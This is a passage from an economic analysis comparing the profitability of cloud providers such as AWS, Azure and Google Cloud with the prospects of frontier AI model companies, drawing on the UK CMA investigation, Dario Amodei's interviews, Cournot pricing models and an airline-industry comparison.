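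The profits are not yet producing free cash flow. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the twelve months to September, mostly because of investment in AI. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, after record capital spending of $51.4 billion (Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). On its October earnings call, Amazon said it expected to invest about $220 billion in 2026, most of it in AWS, whose operating profit runs at about $71 billion a year.

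Profit and cash differ this much because companies spread the cost of new data centres over many years in their accounts. Most of what Amazon has spent in 2026 has therefore not yet reduced AWS's margin. Amazon will have to record that cost whether or not customers fill the new capacity, but revenue will rise with it only if they do. AWS's record before the AI boom is better evidence of what a cloud business can earn than last quarter's 39% margin.

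### Scale, chips and software

Cloud providers can earn high margins while saving their customers money because customers share servers. A business that runs its own servers has to buy enough for its busiest hour. Suppose a hundred companies each need ten servers at their peak and two on average. Separately, they would buy 1,000. If their peaks come at different times, a cloud provider might serve all of them with 300. It could charge each company half of what its own servers would have cost and collect the price of 500 servers after buying 300.

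Large providers also pay lower prices for hardware and electricity, and they spread the cost of their engineers and software over more customers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the industry for almost two years. Its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that larger providers have lower average costs than smaller ones. It also found that entering the business takes a very large investment in data centres and equipment, most of which a company can't recover if it fails.

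Cloud providers also save money by designing their own chips, which avoids most of the mark-up charged by Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Nvidia has in recent years kept more than 70% of its sales as gross profit, so a chip it sells for $100 costs less than $30 to make. A provider that designs its own chip still has to pay for the design and for a factory to produce it, but it can pass some of the saving on to customers and keep the rest. Amazon said on its earnings call that customers using its own Graviton and Trainium chips saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter. That figure covers only the customers' share of the saving.

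The providers also sell software that runs on their machines. A customer can rent a plain virtual computer and install a database on it, or pay AWS more for a database that AWS sets up, backs up and repairs. For one common machine size, AWS's US list price has been 9.6 cents an hour for the plain computer and 17.1 cents with MySQL, a free database, installed and managed. AWS didn't have to write MySQL, and it automates most of the upkeep, so much of the extra 78% is probably profit. Google Cloud now has 18 product lines that each bring in more than $1 billion a year.

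Microsoft has an additional advantage because many companies already depend on its Windows Server and SQL Server software. They can run these programs on a rival's cloud, but Microsoft sets the price the rival pays for them. The CMA found that AWS and Google can pay Microsoft more for some products than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers do. Customers use certain Microsoft products disproportionately on Azure, and the CMA concluded that licensing was at least part of the reason.

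### Spending commitments

An idle server costs almost as much to own as a busy one, so cloud providers offer large discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. AWS has advertised savings of up to 72% for commitments of one to three years. The provider earns less per hour but can better predict how much capacity to build, and it can rely on the contracted revenue when borrowing or investing.

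AWS's customers have committed to spend $578 billion, about three years of sales at the current rate. Microsoft's customers have committed $677 billion, though that includes contracts for its other business products. AI companies are among the largest customers behind these totals, so these commitments are less secure than they would be if they came from thousands of ordinary businesses.

The CMA concluded that committed-spend agreements, in their current form, don't shut out competitors. A competitor can still make a profit after offering a discount large enough to win the work. The agreements seem to matter more for keeping data centres full than for locking in customers.

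### Lower prices and higher margins

Cloud prices fell steeply in the first ten years. AWS's standard storage price dropped from 15 cents per gigabyte a month in 2006 to 2.3 cents at the end of 2016. In March 2014 Google cut its computing prices by about a third and its storage prices by about two thirds. AWS announced its own cuts a day later, including an average of 51% on storage, and Microsoft matched them. AWS's operating margin still rose from about 10% in 2014 to 19% in 2015 and 25% in 2016, although price wars like this normally ruin margins.

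Margins can rise in a price war if costs fall faster than prices. Suppose a provider charges $100 for a service that costs it $90. If the price halves to $50 and the cost falls by 60% to $36, the margin rises from 10% to 28%. The provider earns $14 on each unit instead of $10, and customers buy more units at the lower price. Chips and disks improved quickly in those years, and AWS's data centres grew larger and fuller.

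Customers were also moving to more profitable products. The price cuts applied to basic storage and computing, while managed databases and other software made up a growing share of the bill. A customer's total spending could rise every year even though each published price was falling.

Price cuts later became less common. AWS left its standard storage price at 2.3 cents for years after 2016, while the cost of disks kept falling. For computing, it usually introduced a faster machine at a similar price instead of cutting the price of the old one. Customers who stayed on the old machine kept paying the same price even as it became cheaper to provide. By 2025, the CMA found prices rising for some services and falling for others.

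### The cost of leaving

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year, according to the CMA. Large customers often use a second cloud but usually keep most of their spending with one provider.

Regulators have closely examined egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. Moving data in is usually free. At AWS's American list prices in the mid-2020s, moving out a petabyte (a million gigabytes) cost about $54,000, or two and a half months of storage charges for the same data. That discourages leaving but is hardly enough to keep a dissatisfied customer forever. In 2024 all three providers began waiving the fee for customers who leave completely.

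Data transfer fees matter more to a company that uses two clouds at once, because it pays every time data passes between them. The CMA found that they most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their total spending. The fees also give each provider less reason to compete for the other's customers.

Rewriting software is probably the larger obstacle. Each provider's databases, security settings and programming interfaces work a little differently. A company that has used dozens of AWS services for ten years has thousands of programs that depend on them, and its engineers know AWS rather than Azure. To switch, it has to rewrite and test those programs while keeping the business running, all for a discount that the new provider may not maintain. The managed software that raises a provider's margin also makes switching harder, since a plain virtual computer is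 much easier to replace than a specialised database.

### The UK investigation

The CMA took up the case in 2023 after a study by the communications regulator Ofcom, and published its final decision on July 31, 2025. It concluded that competition in the cloud "is not working well". UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

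AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing and storage in the UK and the European Economic Area. Google had 5% to 10%, well below its present 16% of the world market. The market for software platforms was less concentrated. Microsoft had 20% to 30% of it and AWS had 10% to 20%. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) thought smaller software sellers put little pressure on prices because they depend on the large providers' data centres.

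The most important finding for investors is the CMA's conclusion that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns "substantially above" their cost of capital for several years. A business with a high margin can still earn a poor return if it needs a lot of equipment. For example, a company with a 35% margin and $4 of assets for each dollar of sales earns less than 9% a year on those assets, which may not cover its cost of capital. Amazon's accounts fit the CMA's finding, since AWS's operating profit in 2024 was about a quarter of the value of its assets. The CMA did not calculate a return for Google. Its *Appendix E Profitability analysis* notes that Google's cloud business had reported profits only since 2023.

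In a competitive industry, returns that high should attract new companies until prices fall. The CMA said returns had stayed high because entering the market is expensive, there are few large providers, and customers find it difficult to switch. It did not estimate how much customers were overpaying, but gave the illustration that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

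Microsoft and AWS both rejected the conclusions. Microsoft said the report "misses the mark" (ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*). It argued that the market had never been so dynamic and that the remedies left out Google, one of its fastest-growing competitors. AWS said the evidence showed strong competition and that intervention would discourage investment. Google welcomed the findings on Microsoft's licensing.

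Google's growth since then supports Microsoft's point without contradicting the CMA's. Synergy estimates that the world market has doubled in eight quarters, so about half of current spending is new. Google can gain a lot of share by winning new work, even if almost no existing customer leaves AWS or Microsoft. The companies can therefore compete hard for new projects while still earning high profits on old ones. Their combined share has also hardly changed, from 62% a year earlier to 61%.

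The regulatory consequences have been mild so far. The CMA's investigators recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which would allow the regulator to write specific rules for them. In March 2026 its board instead accepted voluntary steps on egress fees and on making services work together, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. However, the CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May and proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for that software in October.

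The CMA also said in October that AWS and Microsoft had reduced switching fees but needed to do more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). In November it asked developers for evidence about the software that controls who may use which systems, and about Kubernetes, an open-source program for running applications across many machines (CMA, 2026, *Business software and cloud services*). Both affect how much work it takes to switch providers.

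On December 8 the European Commission went further, designating AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for very large technology platforms. They have six months to comply with requirements on moving data and switching between software services, and could be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they don't (Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). If the rules make switching much easier, the providers' margins over the next few years will give a better idea of how much of their profit depended on switching being difficult.

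### Conditions for cloud-like profits

The evidence on entry costs, switching and returns is stronger than the evidence on savings from in-house chips, because the CMA had access to the companies' internal figures when it studied the first three, while the chip savings are mostly the providers' own claims. AWS kept a steady margin while Google Cloud lost money for years, which suggests that loyal customers and a growing market protected AWS more than any shortage of competitors did. An AI company doesn't need to meet every condition in the table, but each one it lacks makes a margin like AWS's harder to reach.

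| Condition | The cloud's record | Question for a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Investments earn money for years | Providers expect to use servers for about five or six years | How long does a model sell before a better one replaces it? |
| Costs fall faster than prices | AWS's margin rose from 10% to 25% in the two years after the 2014 price war | Does the cost of serving a token fall faster than its price? |
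| Size lowers costs | Larger providers have lower average costs | Does the largest AI company have the lowest costs? |
| Few companies can enter | Three providers hold 61% of the world market | How many companies can offer a good enough model? |
| Customers rarely leave | Fewer than 1% switch in a year | How much work does it take to change models? |
| Basic services lead to more profitable ones | Managed software costs more than the plain machines under it | Do customers pay extra for products built on the model? |
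| Customers commit in advance | AWS has contracts worth about three years of sales | Have customers promised as much as the company owes its suppliers? |
| Someone can pay for the early losses | Google covered about $20 billion from its other businesses | How long will investors pay, and at what price? |

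## The case that frontier AI will earn profits as the cloud does

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects frontier AI to end up much like the cloud, with a few suppliers earning moderate profits. He made the comparison in August 2025 on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, in a conversation with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He explained the economics more fully in Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, where Patel challenged much of the argument.

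### Few suppliers, different products

Amodei thinks AI will have few suppliers for the same reason the cloud has only three or four large providers, which is that a newcomer needs enormous amounts of capital and rare skills. Facebook, by contrast, became dominant through network effects, meaning that each new user made the service more useful to the others. Amodei expects AI to have "three, maybe four" suppliers. Six months earlier he had told Collison that there were between three and six, depending on how one counts.

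Amodei imagined someone asking an investor for $100 billion to enter the market. The investor would be betting that the new company could learn to do everything the established ones can already do. Patel added that the new company would also reduce the profits it hoped to share, and Amodei agreed.

Know-how is part of the barrier to entry, along with capital. Amodei told Collison that simple research ideas don't stay secret for long because other people discover them independently. He thinks the know-how for building and running very complicated systems is easier to protect, since it belongs to whole teams rather than individuals.

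Amodei also argues that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He knows how similar cloud services are because Anthropic is one of the cloud's largest customers and uses several providers. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different kinds of coding. He compares the models to people, who aren't interchangeable even when they have similar brains and are about the same height.

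Collison pointed out that people once dismissed the cloud as a commodity business too. In his view, a business can have competitors and price-conscious customers without selling a commodity.

### Price competition and Cournot competition

Whether a few suppliers can earn a profit depends on how they compete. Suppose four companies sell identical AI models. Each spends $5 to serve one more unit of work (the marginal cost) and charges $6. If they compete on price and have plenty of spare compute, one can charge $5.99 and take all the customers. The others respond, and the price keeps falling until it reaches $5, which leaves nothing to pay for training. This can happen with only two companies.

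Amodei told Patel that he expects a Cournot equilibrium instead. In a Cournot market, companies choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price (*Institutional AI*, 2026). For AI companies, this roughly means choosing how much compute to buy for serving customers.

Suppose the four companies each sell 10 billion units a year at $6, each unit costs $5 to supply, and every extra billion units on the market lowers the price by 10 cents. A company that sold one billion more would make a profit of 90 cents on each of them, or $0.9 billion. But it would also lose 10 cents on each of the 10 billion units it already sells, or $1 billion, so its total profit would fall. Cutting output by a billion units would also reduce its profit, so the price stays at $6.

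The general formula for identical products is:

margin over marginal cost = market share ÷ elasticity of demand

In this example, total purchases fall 1.5% when the price rises 1%, an elasticity of 1.5. Four equal companies have 25% of the market each, so their margin is 25% ÷ 1.5, or 17%. Two equal companies would earn 33% at the same elasticity. A company with a larger share loses more from a lower price, so it limits its supply more.

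Real market shares are unequal. Anthropic had 40% of business spending on AI models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, according to estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). With the same elasticity, the formula would give them margins of 27%, 18% and 14%.

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of demand. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how customers responded when one of the companies hosting a model changed the price, and found a short-run elasticity just above one. Customers probably respond less when every seller raises prices together, which would mean higher margins. But given a year or two, they can redesign their software to use fewer tokens, which would mean lower margins.

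Cournot's model fits AI best when compute is scarce. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to choose its capacity long before it knows how much customers will want. If its chips are all busy, it gains nothing by undercutting a competitor. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) also suggests that limited capacity may stop any one provider from capturing the market. But if the companies overbuild, each would rather sell computing time cheaply than leave chips idle, which could start a price war.

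The industry has already come close to pure price competition. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, November 2024) reported that many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. By February 2026, Amodei was describing gross margins as "very positive". He runs one of the sellers and has an interest in saying so, but his account is consistent with demand having outgrown the supply of compute.

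### How product differences raise the margin

If AI models differ, a company can raise its price without losing all its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a version of Cournot's model of competition in which a single number represents how similar the products are. The paper applies it to companies that build products with AI, but the same mathematics works for companies that sell the AI models.

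The table keeps the four companies, the $5 serving cost and the same demand for each product. In the third row, each unit a competitor sells lowers a company's price half as much as each unit the company sells itself.

| Type of competition | Price | Margin over marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| On price, identical products | $5.00 | 0% |
| Cournot, identical products | $6.00 | 17% |
| Cournot, half as much effect on each other's prices | $6.43 | 22% |
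| Cournot, unrelated products | $7.50 | 33% |

Product differences also protect companies that compete on price. Such a company's most profitable margin is one divided by its own elasticity, the percentage of sales it loses when it alone raises its price by 1%. That margin is 33% if the company would lose 3% of its sales, and rises to 50% if it would lose 2%.

Some evidence supports Amodei's claim about the differences between models. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, and found that no single model led in every type of work. When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, it mainly took customers from older versions of Sonnet. If the models had been interchangeable, the new version should have taken more from competitors.

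Tests of overall quality show much smaller differences. In a ranking based on people's choices between two anonymous answers, the top model would beat the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time, so Korinek and Vipra considered the leading models close substitutes. But two models can be equally good on average and still suit different customers, so the ranking doesn't settle whether they are substitutes. Brookings agrees with Amodei that a few companies dominate, but thinks they sell a commodity.

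### Paying for training

All these margins exclude the cost of training. Cloud providers also have large costs to recover, but they don't need to develop a better product every few months to keep their customers, as AI companies do.

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training and half on serving customers. The half that serves customers brings in $150 billion of revenue. After paying for all its compute, the company has $50 billion left.

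The example requires a gross margin of 67%. More generally, a company can pay for its compute only if its gross margin is higher than the share of compute it uses for training. If it uses half its compute for training, it needs a gross margin above 50%. At the 17% margin of four identical companies, it could use only 17% of its compute for training. To reach the 27.5% operating margin that Damodaran forecasts for Anthropic, a company that uses half its compute for training would need a gross margin of 64%, and more once staff, marketing and other overheads are included.

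Three equal companies with identical models would earn a 67% margin only if a 10% price increase reduced total purchases by 5% (an elasticity of 0.5). Companies that have different models and compete on price can earn the same margin if each would lose 1.5% of its sales by raising its own price 1%. Amodei's argument therefore depends much more on product differences than on the small number of companies.

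Patel asked why a company would spend only half its compute on training. If better models are so valuable, it should train more and give up the profit. Amodei replied that the returns diminish. Raising training's share of compute from 50% to 70% makes the training budget 1.4 times as large but improves the model only slightly, so the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or paying engineers. Patel was not convinced, since even a small improvement in an AI that works like a genius could be worth a lot.

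Amodei also acknowledged that competition will push up research budgets, which could use up the profit even if nobody cuts prices. If all three companies spend another $20 billion and their models improve equally, none gains customers and each is $20 billion poorer. Diminishing returns limit this spending only if a slightly better model wins only slightly more business. If customers move in large numbers to whichever model is best, even a small lead can justify spending a great deal.

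Patel then pointed out that there were already three leading companies and none was making a profit. Amodei said this was because each company was spending far more on its next model than it had spent on the one earning its revenue, even when that older model was profitable by itself. Compute is growing about threefold a year, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow only 10% to 20%, so training budgets will eventually have to grow more slowly. He expects the difference in spending between models to shrink as a result.

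In response, Patel made his best objection, that a company's margin depends on how much better its product is than the alternative, so AI companies need to keep improving their models to earn anything. Amodei disagreed and returned to the comparison with the cloud, where high entry costs protect profits. That comparison holds as long as the only good alternative to one frontier model is another. But if progress slows along with spending, companies behind the frontier have time to catch up, and there may be more than three or four good suppliers.

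### How hard it is to enter

Training gives large companies an advantage through economies of scale, because it costs the same however many customers use the model. If training costs $8 billion a year, a company selling 10 billion units has to recover 80 cents on each, while one selling 2 billion has to recover $4. Korinek and Vipra also found large economies of scope, which are savings from using the same asset for several products. One model can check computer code, edit articles and plan holidays, so a company doesn't have to train a separate model for each.

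Spending on compute to train frontier systems has also risen quickly, roughly tripling every year according to an estimate Korinek and Vipra cite. If the market stayed the same size, fewer and fewer companies could afford to compete. But the market is growing too, and they could not say whether it would grow faster than training costs.

High costs can discourage newcomers even when the existing companies are profitable. In the earlier example, four companies with identical models each earned a gross profit of $10 billion. If each spends $8 billion on training, it keeps $2 billion. A fifth company would lower the price to $5.83 and each company's gross profit to $6.9 billion, so all five would lose money. Investors who foresee this won't fund a fifth company.

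Training costs alone don't protect very large profits, though. If training cost less than $6.9 billion in this example, a fifth company could enter and make money. The original four can therefore earn at most about $3 billion each, or 5% of revenue, without attracting a new competitor. To earn margins like AWS's, they need advantages that a newcomer can't gain by spending as much on training, such as Amodei's know-how, a trusted name or customers who are reluctant to switch.

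Predictions about new companies entering the market have a poor record. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. OpenAI's GPT-4 then had a clear lead. By the time Vipra and Korinek revised the paper in November 2024, 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4. One was xAI, whose model reached the top three on a popular ranking within 17 months of the company's founding.

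The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief, counted 47 developers of language models in April, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers with the best model available at a given price had risen from two to eight over three years, and a model typically kept that position for only a few months.

These counts weaken the claim that few companies can build a good model more than the claim that few can sell one. In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90% of the market for business customers, and Brookings did not consider xAI a significant competitor there. The OECD also calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning a few sellers dominate it, despite the new developers. Even Apple, which could easily have afforded to train its own frontier model, chose to use Google's.

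### If AI builds the next AI

Amodei raised one possible exception himself. If AI models learn to build new models on their own, the expertise that keeps newcomers out could spread across the economy. He thinks this would turn almost every industry into a commodity business at the same time, since anyone could build anything. He doesn't expect it until well after AI reaches what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

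Patel thought AI companies might lose their advantage sooner than other companies. He argued that AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intelligence, which advanced AI would make abundant, and that new methods in AI already spread faster than in most technologies. Amodei replied that AI research involves more than coding and that some parts are speeding up less. Once AI is building its own successors, he expects the rest of the economy to move at a similar pace.

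Korinek and Vipra described how the same ability could produce a monopoly instead. A company with the best internal models can use them to develop their successors faster, which may increase its lead with each generation. The outcome depends on whether competitors have access to equally good models for their own research. Anthropic's terms, as quoted by Brookings, already forbid customers from using its models to train competing ones.

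### The cloud's conditions applied to AI

Amodei's argument covers some of the conditions behind the cloud's profits better than others.

| Condition | Amodei's view | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Investments earn money for years | Unproven | A model loses customers once better ones appear, though know-how may last longer |
| Costs fall faster than prices | Unproven | He calls inference efficient but doesn't compare the two trends |
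| Size lowers costs | AI meets it | One training bill can support more customers and more uses |
| Few companies can enter | AI meets it | Three companies have most business sales, but many more can build good models |
| Customers rarely leave | Unproven | He expects product differences and personalisation to keep them |
| Basic services lead to more profitable ones | AI meets it | Claude Code has grown quickly, but sales growth doesn't show its margin |
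| Customers commit in advance | Unproven | He considers business customers steadier than consumers, but many pay by the token |
| Someone can pay for the early losses | AI meets it | Growing revenue has persuaded investors so far |

Amodei claims that AI's main advantage over the cloud is that competing products differ more. Product differences are not on the list because the cloud became profitable without large ones. AI companies would need the differences between models to help keep customers from leaving, as switching costs do for the cloud.

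Amodei also told Collison that Anthropic was starting to present itself as a "one-stop shop", as cloud providers do, with applications as well as direct access to its models. *Up the Stack* argues that competition will push the price of inference towards its marginal cost, and that AI companies are more likely to find lasting profits outside chips, data centres and models. If so, their applications matter more than Amodei's argument about models suggests.

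Applications may also let a company charge according to what its work is worth. Amodei contrasted a suggestion to restart a computer, worth perhaps a few cents, with one for improving a drug molecule, which could be worth tens of millions of dollars. He expects some customers to pay for results rather than tokens. But a drug company will pay that much only if it can't get equally good advice from another model for less.

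An AI company that sells applications competes with customers who build their own on its models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a supplier that can give competing applications worse service than it gives its own. The paper models only one supplier in detail and includes customers' moves to other suppliers in a single overall response to bad service. That response could be strong for Anthropic, because a badly treated customer can switch to OpenAI or Google.

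How easily customers can switch models is the least certain part of the comparison with the cloud. The OECD lists switching costs as a feature of cloud infrastructure and of AI applications, but not of the models themselves. Collison thought personalisation would eventually make people reluctant to change models, and Amodei agreed, but AI products had barely begun to offer it when they spoke.

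## The case that AI models will be sold near cost

Sceptics think competition will push the price of AI models down towards the cost of serving each customer, leaving little to pay for training, and that other companies in the supply chain will keep most of the profit. AI would then resemble the airline industry, which is essential but makes its shareholders very little money. Airlines carry about five billion passengers a year, but McKinsey's *Which aviation subsectors are flying high and which face turbulence* shows that their combined return on capital has fallen short of what investors require every year since at least 1996.

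### The airline comparison

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024) that businesses with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, such as airlines, "almost always see prices competed down to marginal cost" unless they have a monopoly or an oligopoly.

Cahn's argument was about data centres that rent out AI chips by the hour, not AI models. He contrasted that market, which new companies kept entering, with the ordinary cloud, which had become an oligopoly. Dubach later applied the argument to models in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. The argument fits models only if the companies that make them don't form the protected oligopoly that Amodei expects.

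An airline pays for most of a flight whether or not anyone buys a ticket. Suppose a plane has 200 seats and costs $30,000 to fly, plus $20 for each passenger, and two airlines share 250 passengers on the same route. With 125 passengers each, they have to charge $260 to break even. If one cuts its fare to $200 and fills its plane, it makes $6,000, while the other is left with 50 passengers and loses $18,000. The second airline has to cut its fare too. It gains from every extra passenger who pays more than $20, because the plane is leaving anyway, so fares can fall far below the $260 both airlines need.

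An AI company also pays for training before it sells anything, and it often owes rent on its chips whether or not customers use them. Suppose a unit of work costs $5 to serve, and $4 of that is rent. While compute is scarce, the company can charge well over $5. If its chips are idle, it gains from any price above $1. In a glut, models could therefore sell for less than the full cost of serving them.

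In the table, the 2025 figures and the 2026 cost of capital come from *Middle East disruptions high fuel prices halve airline industry profitability* (2026), which the International Air Transport Association (IATA) published in June. The rest are IATA's December forecasts, taken from IANS's *Airlines globally likely to earn just $2.7 per passenger in 2027* (2026).

| World airlines | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
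|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.07 trillion | $1.21 trillion | $1.32 trillion |
| Net profit | $45 billion | $21.6 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Net margin | 4.2% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Return on invested capital | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Cost of capital | not given | 8.5% | 8.9% |

War in the Middle East and a 70% rise in jet fuel prices explain much of the fall since 2025, but IATA considers returns below the cost of capital normal for airlines "even in the best of times". Anthropic could not justify its valuation with margins like these. At a 4.2% margin, it would need $6.4 trillion of revenue, more than five times that of all the world's airlines combined, to earn the $270 billion profit in the stricter of the earlier calculations for 2036.

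Cahn has become more hopeful about AI revenue. In Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* (late 2025), he warned that data-centre spending might prove badly timed but expected businesses to keep adopting AI. His July 2026 update, *AI's $1.5T Question*, estimates that customers must eventually spend $1.5 trillion to justify one year of data-centre construction, up from $600 billion two years earlier. He thinks AI coding has made it clearer how companies could earn that money, and he admired Anthropic's growth. His estimate is of total customer spending and doesn't show which companies would profit.

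In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans expects AI models to become low-margin infrastructure once the shortage of compute eases, and the value to go to products built on top of them. He says repeatedly that nobody can know yet, but he thinks any more profitable outcome would require a change that hasn't happened, such as fewer competitors at the frontier or a network effect that helps the leader stay ahead.

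### How little work it takes to change models

Nearly every major supplier accepts OpenAI's format for sending text to a model. According to Dubach, a developer can often change models by editing two lines of code. Switching is even easier with a gateway such as LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects to more than 100 suppliers through a single interface. A company can use it to send easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. Evans imagines an extreme version in which such programs auction every task among hundreds of suppliers.

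Contracts don't bind many customers either. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic still has to pay for its compute. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester advises those customers to resist long-term contracts and consider several models.

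Large bills give customers a reason to look for cheaper models. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) quotes a consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the start-up Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". He thought some open models were just as good.

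Replacing an agent is harder than replacing a model behind a simple feature. A company that uses a coding agent writes instructions for it, gives it access to internal systems and builds checks for its usual mistakes. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes Claude Code as deeply embedded in the systems that customers use to test and release software and to comply with regulations. The report estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months and predicts that switching costs will last longer. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* predicts that products built around a client's private data will also be harder to replace.

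It isn't clear that Anthropic has reached that position with most customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes lists becoming almost impossible to replace among the hurdles the company still faces. Much of what an agent learns about a project is also ordinary text, which a competitor's agent can read. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans suggested that developers could use AI to write the code needed to use a second supplier. Having to rewrite software is probably the main obstacle to leaving a cloud provider, and coding agents do that kind of work. Better agents could therefore make it easier for customers to switch to another AI company.

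### Imitation and open-weight models

In February 2026 Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with frontier models of roughly equal ability, overtaking one another every few weeks. He knew of no equivalent to the network effects that gave Windows a lead its competitors could not close. By July, Meta and xAI had both returned to the leaderboards after being far behind.

Competitors catch up quickly partly because they use similar methods and data. They also learn from a new model that a capability is possible, which helps them decide where to spend their research money. Some use distillation, which means sending a leading model a large number of questions and training their own model to give similar answers. They pay for the tokens and the training run, but not for all the failed experiments behind the original. Anthropic's terms forbid this, but the requests can look much like an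 ordinary customer's.

Some imitators then publish their models' parameters. Any company with suitable hardware can sell access to such an open-weight model without having paid to train it, so it can charge close to the cost of inference. Pultz's *Where AI Compute Goes When the Models Stop Getting Better* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reported that four of the top ten models in a popular public ranking had open weights.

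In early 2026 Alibaba charged $0.10 per million input tokens for Qwen 3.5 Flash, while Anthropic charged $3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dubach called this a 97% discount for comparable performance. The evidence for comparable performance was weaker than the evidence for the discount, because it came from Alibaba's own tests of a related Qwen model on selected benchmarks.

The faster competitors catch up with a model, the less time its developer has to recover the cost of training it. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month above its serving costs until competitors match it. It breaks even if the lead lasts six months and loses $2 billion if the lead lasts four. Growing sales make each month of the lead more valuable, but the next model will also cost more to train.

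Dubach expects cheap models to start with easy work and move on to harder work, as small steel mills did in America. In the 1960s these mini-mills made rebar, the cheap bars that reinforce concrete. Nucor built its first mill for $6 million, when a comparable traditional plant cost $500 million or more. The large steelmakers gave up rebar, which earned them little, and concentrated on better products. The mini-mills then moved into structural steel and later sheet metal. Nucor became the largest American steelmaker, and U.S. Steel eventually accepted a takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel.

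But the best steel didn't improve nearly as fast as frontier models do. As long as progress continues, a company that stays four months ahead of its competitors always has something better to sell, even though each of its models leads only briefly.

Distillation also depends on someone else training a better model first. If low prices forced the leading companies to stop developing better models, the imitators would have to pay for that research themselves. Prices might then rise, but too late to help investors who had paid for the earlier models.

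### What a better model is worth

Customers will pay far more for a slightly better model if its mistakes are expensive. Suppose a cheap agent charges $1 for a programming task and succeeds 80% of the time, while the best agent charges $10 and succeeds 90% of the time. Each failure costs $150 of an engineer's time. Including failures, the cheap agent costs $31 per task on average and the best one $25. The best agent would be worth using at any price up to $16:

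highest price worth paying = cheap model's price + difference in success rate × cost of a failure

If the cheap agent improves to 88%, the best one is worth only $4, even though it is as good as before. A frontier company's prices therefore depend on how far ahead it is and on how much customers lose when a task fails. Hard, costly work protects it best, since a customer who only wants emails sorted may be satisfied with last year's model. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* splits the market similarly, with suppliers of basic AI competing on cost and suppliers of premium AI competing on know-how.

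So far, customers have kept paying for the best models. According to Tunguz (2026), in *There's not enough AI*, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. The price of Google's top Gemini model had risen from $1.50 to $12. A paper quoted by dshr (2026) describes inference costs as approaching zero, which is hard to reconcile with these prices or with a half-billion-dollar monthly bill. The cost of a given ability can fall quickly while customers spend more, because they move to better models and use more tokens.

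But high prices during a shortage are weak evidence of what prices will be afterwards. Amazon's chief executive expected demand to exceed the company's capacity through 2027. Evans attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to a sudden rise in demand from one fairly small field, software development. More than $1 trillion of new data-centre investment is coming, and once that capacity is available, frontier companies will find out how much of their pricing power came from better models rather than from the shortage.

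### Who else could keep the profit

AI could create enormous profits without the companies that train the models keeping much of them. These companies buy from suppliers that are hard to replace and sell to customers who may have several alternatives. In aviation, IATA (2022) found that before the pandemic every part of the supply chain except airlines earned more than its cost of capital, while airlines fell short of theirs by an average of $17.9 billion a year.

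The table shows where the money in AI is going now. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* supplies the figures for Nvidia, inference and applications, including those for Cursor, a popular coding tool.

| Part of the chain | Signs of profit | Signs of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia keeps 74.9% of sales as gross profit | Its largest customers design their own chips |
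| Cloud providers | AWS and Google Cloud have operating margins of 39% and 36% | New data centres have turned free cash flow negative |
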